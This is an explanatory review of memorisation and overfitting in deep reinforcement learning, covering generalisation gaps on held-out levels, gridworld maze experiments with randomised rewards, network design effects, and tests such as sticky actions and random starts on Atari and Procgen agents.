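# Memorisation in deep reinforcement learning: discrete gridworlds compared with continuous state spaces

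## Background: levels, seeds and what it means for an agent to memorise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes the environment at that moment, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that is positive for good outcomes, negative for bad ones and often zero. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting state to an end such as reaching an exit, falling over or running out of time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, whereas supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, uses examples labelled with the correct answer.

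A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives, for every state, either one action or a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward that the agent can expect in an episode. Most methods count later rewards for a little less, by multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number just below 1. The value function gives the discounted total that the agent can expect from a state s onwards if it keeps to its policy:

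V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting from s

The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, so a square next to the exit of a maze has a high value even if the agent has earned nothing yet. The Q-function gives the same expectation for a state together with a particular first action, so an agent with accurate Q-values can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

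The simplest way to store values is a table with one row for each state. SARSA, a classic method, uses such a table in its basic form, and a textbook section, *13.9 RL with Generalization*, describes it as a case where the learner "memorizes, but does not generalize". Experience in other states does not change the row for a state the agent has never visited. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which computes values or action probabilities from the state using many adjustable weights. Because all states share those weights, the network produces an output even for states that never came up in training, though that output may be poor. The agent needs these outputs in large problems, where it cannot visit every state. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists this incomplete exploration among the root causes of poor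 generalisation.

Three algorithms recur in the literature on this problem. DQN (Deep Q-Network) trains a network to estimate Q-values and chooses the action with the highest one. A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic) runs several copies of the agent in parallel, which all update one shared policy and value function. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the policy directly but limits how far each update can move it.

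### A maze and a pole

A gridworld is an environment made of squares. A simple example is a small maze seen from above, with twenty open squares, some walls, a key and an exit. The agent stands on one square and can move up, down, left or right. The state consists of the agent's square and whether it has picked up the key, so the maze has forty possible states. A hundred mazes of this size have 4,000 states, which a computer can easily list.

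In a continuous-control task the state consists of real numbers. The standard small example is Cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged upright on top of it from falling. The four numbers in the state are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Angles of 0.0312 and 0.0313 belong to different states, with infinitely many others in between. "Continuous" here refers to the states. Cartpole has only two actions, so DQN can handle it. A simulated robot arm also needs real-valued actions (how much torque to apply at each joint), for which researchers usually use methods such as PPO.

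### Why there was no test set

In supervised learning, researchers routinely train on one set of examples and measure performance on another. Reinforcement learning went without this separation for a long time, partly because its standard problem asks an agent to collect as much reward as possible while it keeps learning in an environment, with no separate test phase. Irpan (2018), then a researcher at Google Brain, repeated a joke in a blog post that deep reinforcement learning was the only area where it was "socially acceptable to train on the test set". *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that work on Atari video games and on MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot-like bodies, evaluates a policy on exactly the environment it was trained in. In this older tradition, "generalisation" meant coping with new states inside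 the same environment.

Researchers can create a test set because randomness in a simulator is reproducible. The program computes everything that looks random from a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed always gives the same result. A maze generator given seed 17, for example, builds the same walls every time. Each seed therefore stands for one level, meaning one fixed configuration of the environment with its layout, objects and starting position. Researchers train the agent on some seeds and keep the others for testing. These held-out levels come from the same generator and follow the same rules, but the agent has never practised on them.

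Kirk and colleagues formalise this as a contextual Markov decision process. The full state is a pair (s′, c). s′ changes as the agent acts, like its square in the maze, while the context c identifies the level and stays constant until the episode ends. Training draws c from one set and testing draws it from another. *Explore-Go* (2024) treats this as a common setting for research on generalisation. Its examples include environments from Minigrid, a collection of gridworlds, and Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels come from a generator. The usual Procgen procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the generator's full range.

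The agent does not normally receive the seed as an input, but in a maze that it sees whole, the pattern of the walls identifies the level just as well. In a continuous-control task, the seed often determines much less. In Cartpole, it sets the starting positions and velocities of the cart and pole, while the physics stays the same for every seed, so a "level" is a starting condition.

Two papers from 2018 used the split by seed to study memorisation. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) applied it to gridworld mazes, and *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) applied it to continuous control. Testing on held-out levels has since become ordinary practice, at least on Procgen. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) examined the released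 evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 and found that eleven test on held-out levels.

### The generalisation gap

With two sets of levels one can measure how much of an agent's performance carries over. Write R(π, c) for the reward that policy π earns on average in an episode on level c. With N training levels c₁ … c_N and M held-out levels d₁ … d_M, the generalisation gap is

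Gap(π) = (1/N) Σ R(π, cᵢ) − (1/M) Σ R(π, dⱼ)

that is, average reward on the training levels minus average reward on the held-out levels. Suppose every maze pays 10 for reaching the exit in time and 0 otherwise. An agent solves all five of its training mazes, for an average of (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10)/5 = 10. On five held-out mazes it earns 10, 0, 0, 10 and 0, an average of 4. The gap is 10 − 4 = 6.

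A second agent that averages 4 on both sets has a gap of zero, though it is no better than the first on new mazes and much worse on the training mazes. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, not to replace it. They point out that a policy that acts at random will probably also have a gap of about zero. The gap is still useful when one agent scores slightly higher on the test levels but drops much further from its training score. A cautious user may then prefer the agent with the smaller drop, because its training results are a better guide to what it will do elsewhere.

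Keshari proposes measuring random play on both sets of levels and comparing the agents' scores with it, as well as with each other. One example is the Procgen game heist, a maze with locks and keys that gives a reward of 10 or 0, like the invented mazes above. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 heist levels for 25 million steps. They averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on held-out ones, a gap of 3.94. Random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 on the same two sets. The agents did much better than chance on the training levels, but on new levels Keshari could not distinguish them from random play (the difference was −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.73 to 0.44). The gap alone would not have shown whether some smaller skill had carried over to the new levels.

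A policy that gives probabilities can act by drawing from them or by always taking the likeliest action, and the two may behave quite differently. In another Procgen game, miner, Keshari's agents earned 5.93 on held-out levels when they drew their actions and 0.60 when they always took the likeliest one, compared with 1.17 for random play. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, and the two rules give nearly the same behaviour once a policy puts most of its probability on one action. Still, two gaps are comparable only if both were measured with the same rule for choosing actions.

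### Memorising a sequence, memorising a level, overfitting

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau use "overfitting" to mean a large generalisation gap. Memorisation is one possible cause, and it comes in two forms that behave very differently when something goes slightly wrong.

An agent can memorise a fixed sequence of actions, known as an open-loop action sequence. If right, right, down, down, right leads to the exit of a particular maze, the agent can earn full reward by replaying that list without looking at the state. This works only if the environment responds in exactly the same way each time, and after a single slip the agent makes every later move from the wrong place. This crude approach can still perform well in a deterministic simulator. Brute, an algorithm that searches for good action sequences and ignores the states in between, beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 Atari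 games, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite in the maze study.

An agent can also memorise a level. It uses the state to choose its actions, but what it has learned is specific to that maze, such as going left on a particular square in a particular pattern of walls. If something pushes it one square off its path, it may well recover, because it may have learned a suitable action for the new square too. In their maze study, Zhang and colleagues describe such an agent as having memorised a "soft" lookup table, meaning one that small disturbances do not break. The agent may still be unable to solve a new maze. From here on, memorisation covers both forms, in which behaviour depends on a particular training level or trajectory rather than on a rule that holds across levels.

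An agent can overfit without doing either. Suppose the exits of all five training mazes happen to lie in the right half of the map, and the agent learns to head right and search there. It applies this rule in every maze, without recognising any of them. The rule is wrong for about half of the mazes that the generator produces, so the agent will still show a gap, and the gap alone is not enough to distinguish it from an agent that has stored five separate routes.

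A small gap doesn't rule out memorisation either. Kirk and colleagues point out that if the training and test levels are the same, the gap is zero by definition, even for an agent that has memorised every level. The difference between two averages is therefore not enough to show whether an agent has memorised. One also has to change something about the levels or the rewards that would affect stored answers and general rules differently.

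Memorising a solution is fine if an agent will only ever meet the level it trained on. In a single environment, Irpan writes, "you're free to overfit like crazy". The maze study makes a similar point about people, who carry out many practised movements from muscle memory. This is efficient until conditions change. Learning to ride a bicycle whose handlebars steer the wrong way, for example, can take months. Memorisation becomes harmful when a score on familiar levels is used in place of a score on unfamiliar ones.

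An agent in a gridworld could memorise an action for every state. The hundred small mazes have 4,000 states, so a table with 4,000 rows would be enough. No table could hold every state of the pole on its cart. Zhang and colleagues began their continuous-control study by supposing that solving the task should require generalisation, because training cannot cover all possible starting states. But they also observe that a simulator is a deterministic program whose only noise comes from the seed, and that with a fixed seed and enough data memorisation is "inevitable". A pole that always starts at exactly the same angle and receives the same pushes will pass through the same states again. Does memorisation depend on whether the states can be listed, or only on how many different levels and starting conditions the agent has met?

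## How agents memorise gridworld mazes

Gridworlds are a convenient starting point for studying memorisation because the experimenter controls how many levels the agent sees, how hard they are and whether they share any rule worth learning. For their 2018 maze study, Zhang and colleagues built their own environment instead of using Atari games so that they could vary these conditions one at a time.

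### The mazes and the training

Every maze contains five objects. A red diamond and a blue diamond are worth +1 each, while a bomb and a lightning bolt are worth −1 each. The fifth object, a key, is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent earns the maximum total of 2.1 by collecting both diamonds, avoiding the bomb and the lightning bolt, and then taking the key. If it has not taken the key after 200 steps, the episode ends and it loses 1. It also loses 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall, but ordinary moves carry no penalty. An untrained agent that moves at random tends to run out of time, so its expected total is negative.

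The mazes come in three versions. BASIC is an empty room of 9 × 9 squares. BLOCKS is a 13 × 13 room with eight single-square obstacles in random places. TUNNEL is also 13 × 13, but its random internal walls form long corridors, which make it the hardest of the three to navigate. The generator ensures that every maze has at least one route to all the valuable objects and the key.

The agent sees the whole maze as a stack of grids. One grid marks the walls, another marks the agent's square, and each object has its own grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. Its input does not include the value of any object, so it has to learn that diamonds are good and bombs are bad by collecting them.

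Zhang and colleagues trained agents using A3C, with four copies of the agent, called workers, playing the training levels. A fifth worker played only held-out levels. It kept copying the latest version of the shared network but never sent updates back, so its play could not influence training. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels for up to about a billion steps. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so a billion steps make at least five million episodes, or 500,000 attempts per maze in a set of 10 and 500 per maze in a set of 10,000.

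Deep reinforcement learning sometimes fails completely because of unlucky starting weights. To filter out such failures, the researchers ran 20 training jobs for every condition, randomly varying the network design and learning rate, and reported the agents with the highest training reward. The published scores therefore reflect the best learners rather than typical ones. In tests of how much an agent can memorise, this method selects the best memorisers. It does not favour agents that generalise, because the researchers did not use the held-out levels to choose agents.

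### Equal scores in training, unequal scores on new mazes

The best agents reached the optimal training reward in all three kinds of maze and with every number of training levels. Their rewards on held-out levels ranged from negative to perfect, rising with the number of training levels and falling as the mazes got harder. Agents trained on only ten levels did badly on held-out levels even in the empty room.

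In BASIC, agents with the study's standard type of network scored an average of −0.1 on new levels after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. All four groups scored 2.1 on their training levels, so the generalisation gap shrank from 2.2 to 0.9, then 0.1, then zero.

The length of training mattered less. For a few agents with small training sets, held-out reward fell as training went on, as often happens in supervised learning. For many others it stayed level to the end, so stopping early would have helped only some agents.

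The researchers also traced the path of an agent trained on ten TUNNEL mazes. In one of those mazes, it collected both diamonds and reached the key in about 32 moves. In a maze it had never seen, it took a diamond near its starting square and then stayed in the same corner until time ran out. Judging by the reward it lost, it tried to walk into a wall 48 times. It had not reliably learned that walls block movement, which is true in every maze. The researchers picked these mazes by hand as representative cases, so the traces illustrate the average results but are not further evidence for them.

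All this is evidence of overfitting, but a false rule could have caused it as well as memorisation.

### Rewards that no rule can predict

Zhang and colleagues saw reason to expect rather little memorisation, because the networks in reinforcement learning are usually smaller than those in supervised learning, and a single maze produces many different states as the agent moves around. A small network might be unable to store so much varied experience, so the agent might have to learn a rule instead.

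To find out, they adapted a test from image classification. Researchers give every training picture a random label, so a photograph of a dog may be labelled "aeroplane", and check whether the network can still learn the labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) explains that random labels remove any meaningful relationship between pictures and labels, so a network that fits them must have memorised them.

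The maze version randomises rewards instead of labels. The researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels with probability p. The level's seed determined the flips, so a diamond that gave a reward of −1 in a particular maze did so every time the agent played that maze. If every object in a level came out negative, they drew the signs again. Otherwise, they rescaled the rewards to keep the best possible total at 2.1. The held-out levels kept their ordinary rewards.

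Suppose the rewards for the red diamond and the bomb change sign in level 17. The agent should now collect the blue diamond and the bomb, and the best total is still 2.1. If only the bomb's reward changes sign in level 18, three objects are worth +1 and the best total would be 3.1, so all rewards in that level are multiplied by 2.1/3.1.

At p = 0.2 a diamond still gives a positive reward in four levels out of five, so an agent can earn a fair amount by collecting diamonds everywhere and needs to memorise only the exceptions. At p = 0.5 diamonds and bombs are each as likely to give a reward of −1 as +1, so the type of object no longer predicts its value. The agent also can't learn an object's value by trial during the episode, because it chooses each action from the current picture, which contains no record of what earlier objects were worth.

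Only the identity of the level still predicts the rewards, and the agent can identify the level only from its layout. In an empty BASIC room, the layout is just the positions of the objects. Five objects can be placed in 81 squares in about three billion ways, so two training levels will almost never look the same. An agent that consistently collects the right objects across levels must have linked each arrangement to its own set of rewards. An agent that hasn't learned these links can do little better than walk straight to the key, which earns an average reward close to zero.

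The table gives the results for BASIC with the standard networks. In each pair, the first number is the average reward on training levels and the second is the average on held-out levels, for the three agents with the best training scores.

| Training levels | p = 0 (ordinary rewards) | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 (random signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
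| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

The low held-out scores at p = 0.5 follow from the design, since no rule learned in training could help on new levels. The more important result is that agents trained on 1,000 random levels still earned 2.0 out of 2.1 on those levels. To score that high, an agent has to know the signs of the four main objects in nearly every level, or about 4,000 separate yes-or-no facts. With 10,000 levels the training score dropped to 1.2, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks were running out of capacity. But 1.2 is still far above what an agent could earn without recognising levels. In TUNNEL the drop was larger, though the agents still earned clearly more than an untrained one.

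In the row for 1,000 levels, agents with the same kinds of network and the same algorithm earned 2.0 or 2.1 in training whatever the value of p, but on new levels they earned 2.0, 1.1 or −0.1, depending on p. The agents in the ordinary mazes could have stored a separate answer for each of their 1,000 levels, as the agents with random signs did, but they learned something that worked almost perfectly in new mazes. A network's capacity to memorise its training levels is therefore a poor guide to whether it will generalise.

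At p = 0.2, increasing the number of levels from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the training reward from 2.0 to 1.6 and raised the held-out reward from 1.1 to 1.5. The agents may have had too many exceptions to store, and so relied on the rule that holds most of the time. However, the larger set also contains ten times as many examples of that rule, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

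Even agents trained with purely random reward signs did not memorise everything. Zhang and colleagues examined one agent trained on 1,000 such levels. In one of its training mazes, the bomb and the lightning were worth +1 and the diamonds −1. The agent collected the bomb and the lightning and left the diamonds alone, even when it started from an unfamiliar square. It must have memorised the rewards of this maze, but it had also learned how to find its way around walls, which works the same way in every maze. Similarly, in image classification, regularities in the pictures can influence what a network learns even if the labels are random.

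### Dense and convolutional networks

The design of the network might determine whether an agent stores answers or learns a rule, if capacity does not. Zhang and colleagues compared dense and convolutional designs. In a dense layer, every unit receives every input through a separate weight. A diamond in the top row and a diamond in the middle of the room enter the network through different weights, so learning to walk towards one does not directly help with the other. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to each patch of the grid in turn, so what the filter learns about diamonds in one corner applies across the whole room.

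Sharing weights in this way suits the ordinary mazes, where a diamond has the same value wherever it lies. It helps less when the signs are random, because a diamond's value then depends on the arrangement of the whole level. A network and its training method tend to find some kinds of solution first, a tendency called their inductive bias. Convolutional networks are biased towards rules that hold in every part of the grid.

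The study's dense networks had two or three hidden layers with 64 to 1,024 units each. The figures above are for the standard convolutional networks, which had two to five convolutional layers with up to 64 filters each. A third group of larger convolutional networks had up to seven layers and 512 filters. The next table compares all three groups in BASIC.

| Network | Held-out reward after 100 ordinary levels | After 1,000 ordinary levels | After 10,000 ordinary levels | Training reward on 10,000 levels with random signs |
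|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Larger convolutional | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The larger convolutional networks memorised the most random levels, and on new ordinary mazes they did at least as well as either of the other groups. These results are compatible because the random-sign test measures how much a network can store when no rule is available. Ordinary mazes have a rule, and in training a network would earn 2.1 either by following it or by storing every answer. A convolutional network can represent "diamonds are good" once, in a few shared filters, and every training level then reinforces the same weights, whereas a stored answer for one maze gets reinforcement only from that maze. A dense network lacks much of this advantage because it has to learn the rule again for different parts of the room. Zhang and colleagues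 describe good generalisation as a match between the bias of the network and the regularities of the task, though they add that no formal definition of such a match yet covers realistic problems.

The difference between 1.3 and 1.2 on random levels is too small to show that dense networks memorise more than standard convolutional ones, since each figure is an average over three selected agents, with no measure of spread. The advantage of convolutional networks on new ordinary mazes is larger and appears for every size of training set. Under heavy noise, however, dense networks did better. With 10,000 training levels and p = 0.4, they earned 0.8 on held-out levels, compared with 0.5 for standard and 0.6 for larger convolutional networks. By a rough count, even the smallest dense network had over 300,000 weights, several for each of the 40,000 or so signs in 10,000 random levels. Memorisation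 was therefore probably limited partly by how much the training procedure could get the network to store, and not only by the network's size.

A year later, a different memorisation test gave the opposite result for size. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action. They hid the state from the agent and instead showed it an image that a random network computed from the state. Each level had its own random network, so what an agent learned about the images in one level was no use in another, and it could only memorise them level by level.

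The smallest of Song and colleagues' three convolutional networks, with about 600,000 weights, memorised 30 levels but not 50. The next, with 622,000, memorised two but not five, and the largest, with 823,000, could not memorise even two. In CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, the largest network generalised best and the smallest worst. Song and colleagues attribute this to the larger network's extra residual layers, which add their output to their input and seem to steer training away from memorising. All three networks reached full training reward on related tasks whose images included features common to every level, so the largest did not have a general difficulty with learning. Deeper networks might still be harder to train on meaningless images.

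Larger networks memorised more in the mazes but less in this control problem. The two experiments differ in task, algorithm and network design, and together they rule out any simple law relating size to memorisation. Both show that a larger convolutional network need not generalise worse. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found the same when they trained convolutional networks on the 16 Procgen games. Networks with two or four times as many filters in each layer scored better on held-out levels.

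The difference between dense and convolutional layers still matters for current agents, because most of them contain both. In Impala, a common network for Procgen, convolutional layers process the image and a dense layer then combines their results. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) note in *Impoola* that the dense layer holds 84% of the network's 626,256 weights. They shrank it by first averaging each feature over the whole image, so the dense layer receives how strongly a feature is present but not directly where it is. In the double-width version, this cut the number of weights from 1.44 million to 0.41 million. On Procgen's easy levels, the original network came close to the new one in training but did clearly worse on unseen levels, much as the dense networks did in the mazes. On the hard levels, the new network was also better in training, so some of the improvement may come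 from easier learning rather than less memorisation.

### Evidence from newer agents

The 2018 maze results come from a single algorithm and networks that were small even for that time. Later researchers have varied both, but none seems to have repeated the random-sign test exactly on mazes. Most of the later evidence comes from comparing performance on training and held-out levels.

Perfect training scores with uneven test scores also occur with larger networks and with algorithms other than A3C. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs, including several large ones from image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen scored 10 out of 10 in training and the other three scored 9, but scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO agents strongly overfit small training sets in almost all the Procgen games. Agents seem especially prone to overfitting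 in mazes. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a sizeable gap between training and test scores even after training on 20,000 random mazes, though the agents saw only the 9 × 9 squares around them and so had to remember where they had been.

Cobbe and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating memorisation. They trained agents on Procgen levels in a fixed order. Each episode began on the first level, advanced whenever the agent completed a level, and ended at the agent's first failure. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then presented levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general, even though training scores had improved steadily.

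The most recent comparison uses the Procgen game heist, whose levels resemble mazes. Besides the runs of 25 million steps described earlier, Keshari evaluated agents after 8 million steps, when they averaged 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out ones. Agents in the longer runs averaged 2.5 points higher on training levels but only 0.1 higher on held-out ones, so nearly all the improvement was on levels they had trained on. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

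Memorisation is the most likely explanation for the heist result. It is hard to imagine a false rule that works well across as many as 200 training levels yet gives no measurable advantage on new levels from the same generator. But without a test like the random signs, this is still an inference from the scores.

Researchers have since used random targets in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes DQN agents trained on tasks with random labels to measure how well a network can still learn after long training. In their continuous-control study, Zhang and colleagues divided the state space into bins and gave each bin a random reward multiplier.

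The closest recent counterpart to the maze test involves language models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning to solve problems, with a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. They corrupted the stored answers for a share of the training problems, from none up to 90%. This share is similar to p in the mazes, because a model that earns reward on a corrupted problem has produced a wrong answer. For a Llama model trained on mathematics, the training reward changed in nearly the same way at every level of corruption, but performance on separate mathematics tests deteriorated once half or more of the answers were wrong. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was fitting the noise.

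They also trained models on just eight mathematics problems with correct answers. The Llama model was close to its maximum training reward after 55 updates and had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard test. A Qwen model that had already read large amounts of mathematical text took 302 updates to reach the same stage but gained 29.7 points, so it had learned far more that helped with new problems. When the researchers gave Llama more mathematical text before reinforcement learning, its behaviour came to resemble Qwen's. Earlier training therefore seems to have some of the same effect on language models as convolutional filters have on maze agents, making a general solution easier to find than a set of stored answers.

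## Testing agents on altered versions of their training levels

A low score on held-out levels shows that an agent has overfitted, but not what it has learned. To find out, researchers can change one thing about a level the agent has mastered, for example by disrupting some of its moves, starting it from another square or moving an obstacle. An agent that replays a fixed list of moves fails after the smallest disturbance, while one that follows a general rule should cope with all three changes. Many agents fall between the two.

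### Brute and sticky actions

Brute is a search algorithm that relies purely on memorisation, ignoring the states between its moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. The Arcade Learning Environment is the standard software for training agents on Atari games. The original Atari console had no source of randomness, so a game always begins in the same state and the same moves always have the same result.

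Suppose a game lasts three moves, each of them left or right. In its first episode Brute happens to play left, right, right and scores 2. It stores this sequence as a path in a tree, then works backwards from the end, recording at each point the best score it has reached from there. Untried moves count as minus infinity, so Brute always ranks a move it has tried above one it hasn't. In the next episode it replays the same path, apart from an occasional random move. If a random left on the second move leads to a score of 5, Brute replays that episode's three moves from then on. It needs to try each move only once, because the move will have the same result next time. Brute also makes fewer random moves at points it has visited often, so its search gradually shifts to later parts of the game.

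Its lead on 45 of 55 Atari games, reported in 2015, came from a different scoring procedure from the one that Machado and colleagues used. In their own comparison on five games, Brute beat DQN in two, Asterix and Space Invaders. They then repeated the comparison with sticky actions, which make the environment sometimes carry out the agent's previous action instead of its new one. If aₜ is the action the agent chooses at step t and Aₜ is the action the environment carries out, the rule is

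Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ζ

Aₜ = aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ

where ζ is the stickiness. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of play, without sticky actions and with ζ = 0.25.

| Game | Brute, ζ = 0 | Brute, ζ = 0.25 | DQN, ζ = 0 | DQN, ζ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
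| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute lost at least 60% of its score in every game, while DQN's score never changed by more than about 11%. Both algorithms also trained with sticky actions, so Brute had a chance to adapt. It failed because its tree has a separate branch for every sequence of events. A repeated action matters only where the plan calls for a different one, but a route with 20 such changes can unfold in about a million ways (2²⁰). The chance that it runs exactly as planned is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first unplanned repeat, Brute is usually on a branch it has never explored, and it cannot use what it learned in a nearly identical situation on another branch.

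Machado and colleagues wanted a test that would penalise agents for relying on exact repetition without making the games much harder for other agents. They chose sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action in place of its new one. This is milder than a random delay because the agent can choose a different action at the next step. Replacing some moves with random ones could make a careful agent fall off a ledge. Starting each game from a different state doesn't solve the problem, because the game is still deterministic after the start and Brute can store a separate path for each starting state.

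Sticky actions soon became routine. *Dopamine* (2018) presents a software framework for reinforcement learning research that turns them on by default. In its experiments, they usually lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still scores higher than DQN. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still outperforms the human baseline with sticky actions on. Such results rule out a memorised list of moves, though the agents could still have memorised the level itself.

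### Three agents in the same test

In their maze study, Zhang and colleagues instead trained agents without sticky actions or random starts, then added them when the agents replayed their training levels. An agent that had only memorised these levels should then have done worse. The researchers followed three agents closely, again in hand-picked mazes.

Agent-1 is the agent from the previous section that trained on ten TUNNEL mazes and got stuck in a corner of a new one. With a stickiness of 0.25, it still collected both diamonds and the key in a familiar maze. It took about 46 moves instead of 32 and earned 2.07 out of a possible 2.1, losing 0.03 for walking into walls. At one point it tried to go right but the environment moved it up, and it went back down and tried again.

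Zhang and colleagues then started Agent-1 from a different square of the same maze. It spent the whole episode in the bottom right corner and collected nothing. Its penalties add up to about 134 attempts to walk into a wall in 200 steps. The walls and objects had not moved since training, so Agent-1 had learned what to do only on and around its usual route.

Agent-2 had trained on 10,000 mazes. Starting from the square where Agent-1 had been trapped, it collected the nearest diamond and the key within about ten moves but left the other diamond behind. From another unfamiliar square, it collected everything. With sticky actions, an unlucky repeated move pushed it onto an object worth −1. It played the rest of the maze perfectly and earned about 1.1, roughly a point less than Agent-1 had earned in the same maze at the same stickiness. Such accidents should affect all agents about equally over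 many episodes, but in a single episode with sticky actions, a poor agent can outscore a good one.

Agent-3 had trained on 1,000 mazes with random reward signs. It had memorised the rewards but could navigate even from an unfamiliar square. With sticky actions, it slipped onto a harmful object once and otherwise played perfectly. Neither random starts nor sticky actions exposed its memorisation. A random start changes the agent's position but not the arrangement of objects, which is all Agent-3 needs to identify the level and recall its rewards.

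### Why small disturbances are harmless

Agent-1 has stored the "soft" lookup table mentioned earlier. Unlike a strict table, the agent's network outputs an action for every state, and the action is often good near the usual route. This is probably partly because the agent sampled its moves from its policy's probabilities during training, so it often strayed a square or two from its best route and learned how to get back. A sticky action has much the same effect as one of these stray moves, but a random start can put the agent in a part of the maze where it has had little or no practice.

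Agent-1 still solved its familiar maze in about 44 moves even at a stickiness of 0.99. When an action sticks, the environment repeats the action the agent chose one step earlier, whether or not it carried that action out at the time. At 0.99, almost every action therefore takes effect one step late. This delay does little harm in a corridor, where the right move for one square is usually also right for the next.

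The researchers also tried a version in which the environment repeats the action it last carried out:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ζ

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ

Under this rule, one action can repeat for many steps. At a stickiness of 0.99, the environment keeps repeating the initial "stay" and every agent fails, including those that generalise well. The formula in Machado and colleagues' paper matches the delay version, but their text refers to the previous action "executed by the emulator", which fits the second version. The difference is small at the usual stickiness of 0.25, but anyone who tests with high values has to say which rule they used.

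Neither version could distinguish agents that generalised from agents that did not. In the empty BASIC rooms, agents trained on 10 levels scored almost the same as agents trained on 10,000 at every stickiness, under both rules, but only the agents trained on 10,000 did well on held-out levels.

Random starts did no better at exposing memorisation in these rooms. Agents trained on only ten levels kept high scores on those levels when started from new squares, with or without sticky actions. An empty room has no corridors, and an agent that wanders during training will probably visit most of the 81 squares. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random starts are the better test in their mazes because they change more, but the change has to be large compared with what the agent has already explored. Random starts are also hard to arrange in Atari games, where researchers can't place the player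 anywhere they like, which is one reason sticky actions became the standard there.

### The same changes as training aids

Adding these disturbances during training might prevent memorisation, even if they are a poor way to detect it. An agent that solves each maze from many starting squares gets far more varied practice. When Zhang and colleagues trained agents in BASIC with random starts, scores on held-out levels rose a little, but the agents could still learn levels with random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave similar results, alone or combined with random starts. In BLOCKS, the combination made it harder to memorise large numbers of random levels. In TUNNEL, it raised scores on held-out levels but made no significant difference to training scores, and the agents still overfitted badly.

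These results make sense if the agents are memorising levels rather than sequences of actions. Random starts and sticky actions vary the agent's path through a level, but the layout and rewards stay the same in every episode. An agent can therefore recognise the level and learn a good action for each square. With more variety within a level, the agent's lookup table becomes larger and less rigid, and the agent may also learn to navigate, as Agent-3 did.

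In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested Atari agents that had trained for 200 million frames with a stickiness of 0.25. They changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory, mostly in ways that should make play easier. In Freeway, for example, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, they stopped all the cars. Agents trained with IMPALA, a widely used method, lost more than half their score in 10 of 15 altered games, and agents trained with the other deep learning methods did worse. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved in 13 of the 15.

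An agent trained on Pong can be robust to sticky actions and still depend on the wrong feature. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height from that paddle, and this works just as well with sticky actions. In one altered version, the computer's paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent, and agents that depend on its position play much worse. These agents have overfitted to a pattern that holds throughout the original game, but they need not have memorised any particular sequence or situation. The results are therefore better evidence of overfitting in general than of memorisation.

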